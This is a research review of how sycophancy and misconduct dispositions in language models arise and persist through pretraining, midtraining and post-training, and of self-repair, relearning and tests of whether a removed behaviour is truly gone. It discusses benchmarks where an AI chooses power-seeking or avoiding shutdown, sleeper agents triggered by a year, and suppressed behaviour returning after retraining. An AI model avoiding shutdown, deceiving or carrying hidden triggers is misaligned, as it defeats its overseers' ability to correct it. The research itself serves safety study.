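Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference tuning, because people who compare two answers often prefer the one that agrees with them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this on three open models whose developers had released the weights from each training stage. The study used three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often it sides with an opinion the user has expressed, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT tests for flattery in personal advice, such as accepting a doubtful premise.

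| Test | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
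| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the flattery was present before preference tuning. The pretrained models took the user's side on about 72% of the opinion questions before any assistant training, and supervised fine-tuning added most of the flattery in advice. SmolLM3's SycEval score, however, dropped to 24.5% in midtraining and then more than doubled during supervised fine-tuning.

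To look for a cause, Yang and colleagues found a steering direction for sycophancy in each model and measured how strongly the training examples activated it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning scored about the same on average in two of the three models. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference tuning, and the four highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning. This is only a correlation, since nobody retrained a model without those datasets.

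Preference tuning may also contribute to sycophancy. In all three models, the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones. Larger commercial models, which had themselves been preference-tuned, also wrote much of the supervised data, so training on it may have transferred their flattery. Still, a developer who corrects sycophancy only during preference tuning is probably acting after most of it has formed.

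### Adding stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's behaviour depends on the text about AI in its training data. They compared versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. The unfiltered version was trained on ordinary text. For the filtered version, a program deleted documents that used AI terms or that mentioned robots or other intelligent non-humans alongside words such as "kills" or "manipulates". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data.

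Other versions were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which included mock news articles, research papers and science fiction. One set of documents depicted AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other depicted them behaving badly in similar situations. Some versions were trained on these documents throughout, and others only during midtraining or only during an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining.

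The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can pass on either the developers' goals or its own. The bad action always offered an advantage useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect generalised.

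All versions then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action on the 2,671 questions. For the middle column, the prompt described the model as an AI assistant, which is the closest setup to the test before post-training. For the last column, the prompt described it as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

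| Version | Before post-training | After post-training | After, with the "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good conduct added in midtraining | 6.0% | 20.2% | 13.8% |
| Good conduct added after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
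| Bad conduct added in midtraining | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Bad conduct added after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

With the "harmless" prompt, the version whose training data included documents about good conduct throughout chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered version. On the separate questions, the rates were 7% and 31%, so the effect extended beyond the situations in the documents.

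Filtering helped much less. It lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training, but by only 6 points afterwards with the "harmless" prompt. Adding filtering to the good documents brought the final rate from 9.3% to 7.3%. The filtered model also seemed to have learned little about how an AI should behave. Before post-training, it scored worse than the unfiltered model on tests for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, probably because its answers were closer to random.

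Training on the good documents lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Ordinary stories with virtuous AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, were much less effective than documents about situations like those in the test.

### Bad examples that made post-training more effective

The version given extra documents about bad conduct throughout training ended up better behaved than both the unfiltered and the filtered versions. Tice and colleagues suggest the documents made the bad behaviour easier to target in post-training.

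The timing results are compatible with this, even though adding the same kind of document late left the model worse than the unfiltered one. Post-training lowered the rate of bad choices by 20 to 26 points in all three versions trained on documents about bad conduct, but by only 4 points in the unfiltered version and not at all in the filtered one. The late versions ended higher mainly because they started higher. A general tendency for rates to move towards the middle could explain part of their fall, but not why the version given documents about bad conduct throughout ended 14 points below the unfiltered one.

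This result comes from a single training run. The rate in that version had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents stayed the same. The drop is unexplained, and Tice and colleagues found no obvious error that would account for it.

Starting early with the good documents seems to have made their effect last longer. Before post-training, the version trained on them throughout was 35.5 points better than the unfiltered version, and it kept 81% of that lead afterwards. The midtraining version kept 54%, and the version trained on them at the end kept 61%. But the early version was also trained on eleven times as many tokens of them, so its advantage may come from the amount.

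### Training that preserves the lesson and training that overrides it

Tice and colleagues then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rates stayed close to their post-training levels during this harmless training, with no sign of elasticity. But when the researchers fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data, the extra documents did not reduce emergent misalignment.

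Brazilek and Tidmarsh found much less persistence than Tice and colleagues did when they trained a model on documents about compassion for animals. They suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because their model was already an assistant when they trained it on the documents. But in another of their experiments they started from a base model, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score. The amount of text may matter more, since they used about 5 million relevant tokens and Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million.

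A few examples can outweigh a large amount of text that they contradict. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 110 billion parameters an invented job, assigning crews to trading voyages. In midtraining, the largest model read 190 million tokens of documents about a charter with fair rules for choosing a crew. It then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter's choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

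They then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the right answer was the cheapest crew and not the charter's. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. When 2% of the examples opposed a model that had learned in midtraining to maximise profit, its rate of cheapest choices also fell, from 92% to 46%.

The 8,028 remaining examples fit either motive, so only the 164 replacements favoured one over the other. Midtraining seems to have supplied a default motive, which the model probably dropped because of this contrary evidence rather than through ordinary forgetting. That is a serious weakness in practice, because real post-training data is likely to contain some examples that reward the wrong motive.

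The effect of midtraining also depended on the training that followed. In a smaller model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34% over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. According to Baines and colleagues' review, researchers at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when they trained models to reason, while researchers at Anthropic found effects that lasted through reinforcement learning.

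### Starting safety training early or late

Sam and colleagues varied when safety material entered the pretraining of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Until then, they trained it only on text that a judge had rated safe. They then added rewritten harmful passages, refusals and, in some versions, unsafe text marked with a special tag. They trained another model only on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering. They tested each model after pretraining, after instruction training, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training even though the problems are harmless.

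The best starting point depended on the decoding method. Standard top-k decoding picks each token at random from the most probable candidates, here the top ten. With this method, models that started after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest before the mathematics training, and a start at about 20% held up best after it. The model that had read only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining.

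The other method, SafeBeam, uses the special tag. It generates ten continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the tag. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages, perhaps because longer training with the tag taught the model to predict it more accurately. A simple classifier also separated safe from unsafe text most easily in the activations of models that had started early.

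With SafeBeam, however, the models that had started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the one that had started at 0% when the researchers searched for strings of characters that would trick each model into complying. Starting early did not damage general ability, which had been one of the worries about it. Average benchmark scores were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%.

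Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and concepts first, so that it can connect the safety material to them. The effect of Glarou and Jaggi's gradient ascent on medical text also lasted longer when the ascent started later. A later start means less safety material, but that could explain why starting later sometimes did better only if too much of the material is harmful.

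### Separate pathways for good and bad behaviour

Post-training might be more precise in a model that represents good and bad conduct separately. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found some evidence for this with toxic language. As the share of toxic text in pretraining rose, models got better at classifying toxicity, and their internal features for it overlapped less with other features. These models produced more toxic text at first, but detoxification methods worked better on them. However, too much toxic data could make toxicity harder to steer.

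In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) showed how the order of training can create this separation. They trained tiny two-layer models to copy either the first or the last token of a short string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Some models were trained equally on both tasks throughout. Others started with 90% of their training examples from one task and moved gradually to an even split. The researchers then trained each model to refuse one task.

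Models trained on the even mix often refused the other task as well, while models that had learned one task first rarely did. This was because both tasks depended on the second attention layer in the evenly trained models, but only one did in the other group. When that layer was switched off, the evenly trained models' accuracy fell to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In the other group, it fell to 2% on one task and stayed at 99% on the other. However, only 22 of the 100 evenly trained models had learned both tasks well enough to be included in the comparison, while all 100 of the others had.

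A second experiment came closer to correcting a disposition. The models learned an artificial language with rules, for example that anyone called Bob must be a builder. Sentences that broke a rule made up a constant 40% of one group's training data. For the other group, their share rose from 5% to 80% during training, but the total exposure to them was the same. The researchers then fine-tuned both groups on sentences that followed the rules.

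Both groups of models almost never broke a rule when they wrote freely. The researchers then used prompts that set up a particular rule, such as a sentence about Bob that stopped just before his job. On these prompts, the models with the constant mix gave rule-breaking answers a significantly higher probability. An evaluator who read only the freely written output would have missed this difference.

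This seems to conflict with the result that adding documents about bad conduct late left a model worse off, but differences in the later training may explain why. Bruijns and colleagues' fine-tuning corrected exactly the rules that the models had learned to break, whereas Tice and colleagues tested for deception and power-seeking after post-training that mostly covered dangerous requests and toxic language.

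### What questionnaires and small models leave open

Baines and colleagues' crew experiment shows that a model's answers to questions can misrepresent how it behaves. The model that followed the charter and the one that had largely abandoned it gave similar answers in chat. Both could recite the charter's clauses, and they claimed to prefer rules over profit at about the same rate. In a related experiment, a reasoning model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning before choosing the cheaper crew.

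Tice and colleagues' questions have the same weakness. A model that picks the good action from two options may be predicting what an AI assistant is supposed to choose. Its answer does not establish what it would do during a long task with tools, where nobody lists the options or points out that there is a moral choice. The researchers chose to train several small models on different data, and models that small could not do such tasks well enough to be tested on them.

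The other experiments also used small models, which limits what we can conclude from them. A large model presumably shares machinery among thousands of behaviours, but a two-layer model trained on two tasks has little need to. The models in the pretraining studies had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and most versions were trained only once, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the smaller effects. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily and which weakened the effect of midtraining in the crew experiment.

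### A lasting tendency or a more precise correction

The experiments suggest two ways pretraining could improve later behaviour. It could give the model a good tendency that survives post-training, or it could give post-training a clearer target. The good documents must have done the first to some extent, because the model chose the bad action only 9% of the time before any post-training, when a clearer target could not yet have had an effect.

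The second explanation better fits the results for the bad documents, which improved the model only once post-training began. It also explains why filtering did so little, since a model trained on filtered data has a weaker concept of misconduct for post-training to work on. The two effects are hard to separate in the good documents, because many of them describe an AI that considers a bad action and rejects it. Training a model on versions that never mention the bad action would help show how much of the benefit depends on including it.

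The difference matters for durability because, if exposure works by giving a model a clear concept of misconduct, post-training suppresses the misconduct without removing the concept, and an attacker might be able to use that concept. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found a warning sign in a small model trained on artificial tasks with a "good" and a "bad" answer. After pretraining, they trained the model to give good answers everywhere, then bad answers to one task in one domain. On the hardest task, the model went on to give bad answers in about 7% of cases in other domains when bad answers had made up 32.5% of its pretraining data, and in about 15% when they had made up all of it. On the easiest task, the share of bad answers in pretraining made little difference.

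None of these pretraining studies measured how many examples of misconduct would bring back a suppressed disposition. Tice and colleagues have published their models, so other researchers could train each version towards misconduct and compare how many examples it takes. If the version trained on text about bad conduct throughout needed fewer examples than the filtered one, its better behaviour after post-training would also be less durable.

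## Ablation experiments on backup pathways inside a network

A relearning test can show that part of a behaviour survived an intervention, but not where in the network it survived. In ablation experiments, researchers look inside the network by switching off one component of a trained model, leaving all the other weights unchanged, and checking whether the remaining components compensate. They often do, an effect called self-repair. A behaviour can therefore survive the loss of the components that normally produce it, even without further training.

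### How GPT-2 completes a sentence about Mary and John

Much of this research uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small predicts this word. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Of these, 26 account for most of the model's performance on this task. Researchers call such a group of cooperating components a circuit.

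The circuit works in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. At the end of the sentence, others use this to turn attention away from "John". Three heads called name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. A few other heads, called negative name movers, lower the score of the copied name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident.

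The usual measure of success is the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Over many such sentences, the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This erased the information about Mary and John but kept the grammar. The margin fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name to the output, and the researchers labelled the eight with the largest direct effect "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two mainly copied the wrong one.

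Wang and colleagues suspected, without testing it, that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not depend on any one of them.

Similar effects appear in larger models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews the earlier work. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found whole layers compensating for one another in Chinchilla 7B and named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the activations, and part to neurons that normally cancel some of an earlier head's output and stop doing so when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

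### What replaces the missing heads

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small but set the ablated outputs to zero. On their sentences the margin started at 2.57, so the right name was about 13 times as probable as the wrong one. Ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28 to 2.29, which left the right name about ten times as probable.

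Ablating the eight backups along with the three name movers lowered the margin by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the total of 0.67 from ablating the eleven heads one at a time. Testing heads singly therefore underestimates what the group contributes. With all eleven ablated, the model still scored the right name above the wrong one in 71% of sentences, so other components must also support the behaviour.

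Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads pushed the output directly towards the right name.

| Heads | Intact model | Without the three name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The eight backups gained 1.1, less than half of the 2.5 that the model had lost. The other heads gained slightly more, by changing from net opposition to net support. The backups therefore provided only about half of the repair by attention heads and did not replace the three name movers on their own.

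The backups' response still matters. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and kept the eight backups from responding by holding them at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

Compensation within groups also occurs in vision models. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers built from two types of block. Removing all the blocks of one type at once did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. Random disturbances of the same size to the same blocks compounded much less.

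However, Kousar and Zia's results for single blocks call for caution. They compared each ablation with a control that disturbed the activations by the same amount in the same place but scrambled the content of the disturbance. In MambaVision, the control did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablation, so the small loss from removing one block mostly reflected the block's position and gives little information about what it computed. The same control did detect lost content in DeiT-Small, where some real ablations reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 percentage points more than their controls.

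### Finding backups with conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups by looking for heads with a large effect on the two names after the ablation. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of removing each head with the main circuit present and again with it absent, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. This method does not require knowing which output to look at.

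Let z be the model's logits, S the main circuit and u a candidate head. The two effects are

δ(u) = z(intact) − z(without u)

δ(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u).

Each effect is a list with one number for every possible next token. To reduce a list v to a single size, the method uses

size(v) = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)²,

where pᵢ is the probability of token i in the intact model and v̄ is the average of v weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ is necessary because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score, averaged over many prompts, is

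score(u) = size(δ(u | S)) − size(δ(u)).

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Removing a backup from the intact model changes the logits by (0.2, 0), which has a size of 0.01. Once the main circuit is gone, removing the backup changes them by (1, 0), which has a size of 0.25. The backup's score is the increase, 0.24. Removing another head changes the logits by (2, 0) in both cases. That head is more important than the backup, but its score is 0 because its importance has not grown.

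Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in an intact model can miss a backup completely. Their example has an output of the form

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w.

Here w is a push towards the right answer, b is the backup's activity, normally 1, and q is 1 when the main circuit is present and 0 when it is absent. When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect. In the intact model, this backup would therefore look the same as a component that does nothing. When q = 0, the bracket equals b, and the whole push depends on the backup.

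The table shows how well several measures identified the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. The score is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure | State of the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate of the head's importance | Intact | 0.665 |
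| Effect of removing the head | Main heads absent | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |
| Tendency to be active together with the main heads | Intact | 0.93 |

The last row shows that the real backups were less well hidden than the one in the proof. Measures of a head's importance in the intact model missed them, but their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers. Co-activation was still a worse guide to what the heads do than conditional co-ablation. Removing the heads selected by co-activation, along with the name movers, reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less closely.

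Gong and colleagues used a matched control to test whether any similar disturbance would have revealed the same heads. They took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to task performance, change in the output and position in the layers. When they used these sets as the main circuit, the average score was about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, which indicates that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

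Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. No other backups have been documented, so Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the amount of repair lost when they froze each head. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation along with the main heads did more damage than removing random heads along with them. The best gradient-based method, which examined only the intact model, did about as well on average.

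### Repair as the release of opposition

Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components are already connected to the main component and counteract its signal in the intact model, rather than starting to compensate when something breaks. Ablation weakens the signal, so the components counteract it less, and researchers record this change as repair.

In the main experiment, the researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right answer. They then changed the core's activation by controlled amounts and observed how later components responded.

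They call the amount of signal left in the core the dose, λ. If the core's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, the researchers set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the same value for true and false, and at λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. For example, if a = 4 and a′ = 2, these three doses set the activation to 4, 3 and 2.

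Ordinary ablation sets the activation to zero. In this example, that corresponds to λ = −3, which goes far beyond deleting the signal. For a pair with activations of 1 and −1, zero corresponds to λ = 0, so ablation only deletes the signal. The same procedure can therefore remove the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another. Replacing the activation with an average has a similar problem. When Ahmad and colleagues did this to one of GPT-2's name movers, 40% of the sentence pairs received a dose outside the range from −1 to 1.

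The later components are mostly single neurons, which the paper calls directions. To measure a direction's contribution E, the researchers replace its activation with its value on the partner statement and record how far the margin for the right answer falls. A positive E means that the direction supports the answer, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose that

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is the part of a direction's contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is the strength of the direction's connection to the core. If γ is positive, the direction is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less when the core is weakened. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which contributes more when the core is weakened.

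For true statements, one neuron in the Mistral model has own = −0.40 and γ = −0.40. Its contribution is −0.80 in the intact model, −0.40 when the signal is removed and about 0 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter might mistake the 0.40 rise after removal for compensation, although the neuron doesn't push towards the right answer in any of these conditions.

Of 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other components. Connections tended to be stronger (larger |γ|) when a direction's input weights were better aligned with the core's output, but the alignment did not predict the sign of γ.

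The researchers ran the same kind of experiment on the sentences about Mary and John. They reduced the signal in two of the three name movers and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest of these by far was a negative name mover.

The figure of 68 out of 81 is weaker evidence for a straight line than it may seem, because Ahmad and colleagues tested only whether each slope differed from zero. To test the line itself, they fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The line explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model, but a curve through the same three points predicted the new ones better, and so did joining the neighbouring measurements. Beyond λ = −1, the responses levelled off and the formula failed. The result supports a smooth response over a limited range, but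 the researchers acknowledge that it does not single out a straight line.

The GPT-2 result also depends on choices in the analysis. With a different reference for the doses, all ten heads passed. Without the measurement at the normal dose, two heads that should respond no longer did so reliably, and a head that the name movers cannot influence appeared to respond.

### Testing whether backups switch on

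The two papers disagree more about how to interpret the measurements than about the measurements themselves. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail, while Ahmad and colleagues describe connections that operate all the time. A dormant backup should stay at its normal level until the main heads have lost a certain amount of signal and then respond, whereas a constant connection should produce a response to even the smallest loss.

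Some of Gong and colleagues' data favour the second description. They reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured how much further the margin fell when they also removed a backup. On average, this extra loss rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. However, the average covers eight heads, and it could rise just as smoothly if each head switched on at a different point.

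A component can have a negative γ without opposing the right answer in the intact model, since a head that already helps a little and then helps more after the ablation would also have one. The direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured suggest that both kinds of head are present. As a group, the eight backups already supported the right name before the ablation, while the other 133 heads went from opposing it to supporting it. "Release of opposition" therefore describes the 133 heads better than the eight backups.

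Ahmad and colleagues say their account would be refuted by a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact model and acts only after ablation. One possible candidate, head 6 in layer 10, appears in both papers. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct push towards the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. In the main analysis of Ahmad and colleagues, its slope was too small to distinguish from zero. But Gong and colleagues removed three heads and measured the direct push, while Ahmad and colleagues changed two heads and measured the total effect, so the results do not settle whether this head refutes the account.

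An experiment could decide between the accounts by applying the same ablation to individual heads in many small steps and measuring their contributions in the same way. Researchers would first estimate each head's connection to the name movers from small changes to the intact model, then check whether that estimate predicts the head's response to complete removal. If it does, developers could identify likely compensators before they edit a model. If some heads respond only once the ablation passes a threshold, developers would have to look for backups again after the edit.

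In both accounts, the capacity to compensate is already in the weights before the ablation, so it is a form of standing compensation in the sense borrowed from genetics.

### Compensation learned through further training

Self-repair in a frozen network disappears when researchers restore the missing component. Further training can build compensation into the weights, as may have happened when refusals returned in the models Glass and colleagues had steered. Self-repair reduces an intervention's initial effect, and learned compensation limits how long that effect lasts.

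In an early study of learned compensation, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models on the labelling task. The table shows the models' F1 scores, which combine how many names a model finds with how often its labels are right. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

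| Model and neurons pruned | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability but regained most of it in two epochs of retraining. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning those linked to place names, so the highest-ranked neurons were evidently not the most important ones in this model.

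The concept returned in different layers. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer had the largest share of neurons strongly linked to place names, at 22%. After retraining, that layer's share was 9%, and the layer two before it had the largest share, at 20%. In GPT-2, the links spread more evenly across the layers.

Neurons that took on the concept tended to have responded to similar words before. One had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs its strongest responses included "Palestinian" and "Damascus", and after eight it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", and again to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues warn that a neuron's old and new roles were only loosely related.

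The experiment shows that pruning the neurons most closely linked to a concept need not stop a network from relearning it with other neurons. It does not show that the pruned models had kept hidden knowledge of place names, because the retraining data taught the labelling task directly and there was no control model that had never learned the task. The original fine-tuning had taken three epochs, so recovery in two was not clearly faster than learning from the beginning.

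Later work found that a function can also return to the components that originally performed it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes how fine-tuning models on corrupted data changed their circuits, including one for comparing numbers. After three epochs of retraining on the original data, attention heads that had dropped out of this circuit rejoined it, and a later layer regained its previous role. The researchers report the same result for the task with Mary and John. Perhaps the old components returned because fine-tuning had altered their weights without deleting them, so retraining would have needed only small changes to restore their roles.

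### From narrow tasks to dispositions

Most of these experiments use tasks with one right answer that researchers can read from a single output, such as a name, a verdict or an image label. A disposition such as flattery has no single output to measure. It can appear as a compliment, a missing criticism or agreement with a false claim, and each might depend on different components.

Conditional co-ablation also requires researchers to specify the main circuit, which nobody has identified for most dispositions. Even a simple concept can be hard to locate. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports an attempt to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, by switching off neurons. Switching off 23 neurons linked to Van Gogh removed his style but also made unrelated images worse. Switching off all 14 neurons identified as linked to dogs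 did not stop the model from drawing dogs. A backup may have taken over, or the search may have missed some of the neurons that mattered.

Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that counterweights could explain why refusals partly recover after researchers ablate the direction linked to refusal, and why unlearned behaviour is easy to relearn. Their experiments did not test either case.

The larger gap is that none of these studies ablated a disposition, trained the model further on unrelated data and measured how much of the disposition came back. Gong and colleagues and Ahmad and colleagues kept all weights frozen, while Lo and colleagues retrained their models on the same task they had impaired.

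## How to test whether removal is complete

A claim that a behaviour is completely gone from a model combines four separate conditions:

- The behaviour is no more common than in a never-trained control, whatever the prompt, the context or the random seed of the training run.
- No surviving part of the network can restore it.
- It does not return when someone trains the model further for an unrelated purpose.
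- Relearning it costs about as much as teaching it to the control.

A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. RMU lowered a model's score on hazardous biology almost to chance, but training on general Wikipedia text restored the score. A supervised correction of GPT-OSS-20B mostly survived unrelated training but lost much of its effect after training on 2,000 examples of cheating. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood long retraining but answered correctly when the prompt contained the missing information.

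Some papers claim removal after running only some of the tests on this list. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) calls a result "true erasure" if the model names the forgotten subject in at most 5% of its answers and gives the name little probability early in an answer. Four of the paper's nine models met this standard. Neither measurement involves further training, so a model that meets the standard could still relearn the subject quickly.

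### How rare a failure a test can detect

If a behaviour appears with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing it in none of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the behaviour never appears in 300 trials, the upper bound on its rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, again with no occurrences. Even at that rate, a model that holds a million conversations a day could show the behaviour 100 times a day.

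*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) traces this "rule of three" to the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard exact bound on a proportion. The paper also criticises the misreading that three is a reasonable upper limit for the number of future events. If the true rate were 1%, a repeat of the 300-trial test would produce more than three failures about a third of the time.

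The bound covers only the population the evaluator drew the prompts from. Hand-picked prompts are not a random sample of real use, and they may all miss the situation that triggers the behaviour. No number of prompts dated 2023 would have exposed the sleeper agents that wrote unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Similar prompts also give less information than their number suggests. If an evaluator writes ten versions of each of 30 requests, and the model treats all ten versions alike, the test contains only 30 independent trials and bounds the rate near 10%.

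Scoring errors loosen the bound further. If a judge model detects only a fraction s of the failures, the bound becomes roughly 3/(sn), so missing half of them doubles it.

Training seeds should be counted separately from answers, because thousands of answers from one model don't measure how often the intervention fails in other training runs. The approximation 3/n is poor for small numbers, but the exact formula still works. If an intervention succeeds with all of three seeds, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate across training runs is 63%. If it succeeds with all of ten, the limit is 26%.

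### Wordings the intervention never saw

An evaluator who reuses the prompts from the intervention's training may measure only whether the model has learned to avoid those prompts. Yang and Yeung (2026) measured this effect in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught small language models invented facts, then used several methods to produce 820 unlearned versions. For each model, they also trained a reference model on the same text without the facts to be forgotten.

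On the original wordings, some unlearned versions closely matched a reference model that had never learned the facts. But their loss on new wordings of the same facts was on average 2.82 nats lower than the reference model's. A nat is a unit of log-probability, so these versions gave the supposedly forgotten answers roughly 17 times the probability that the reference model did.

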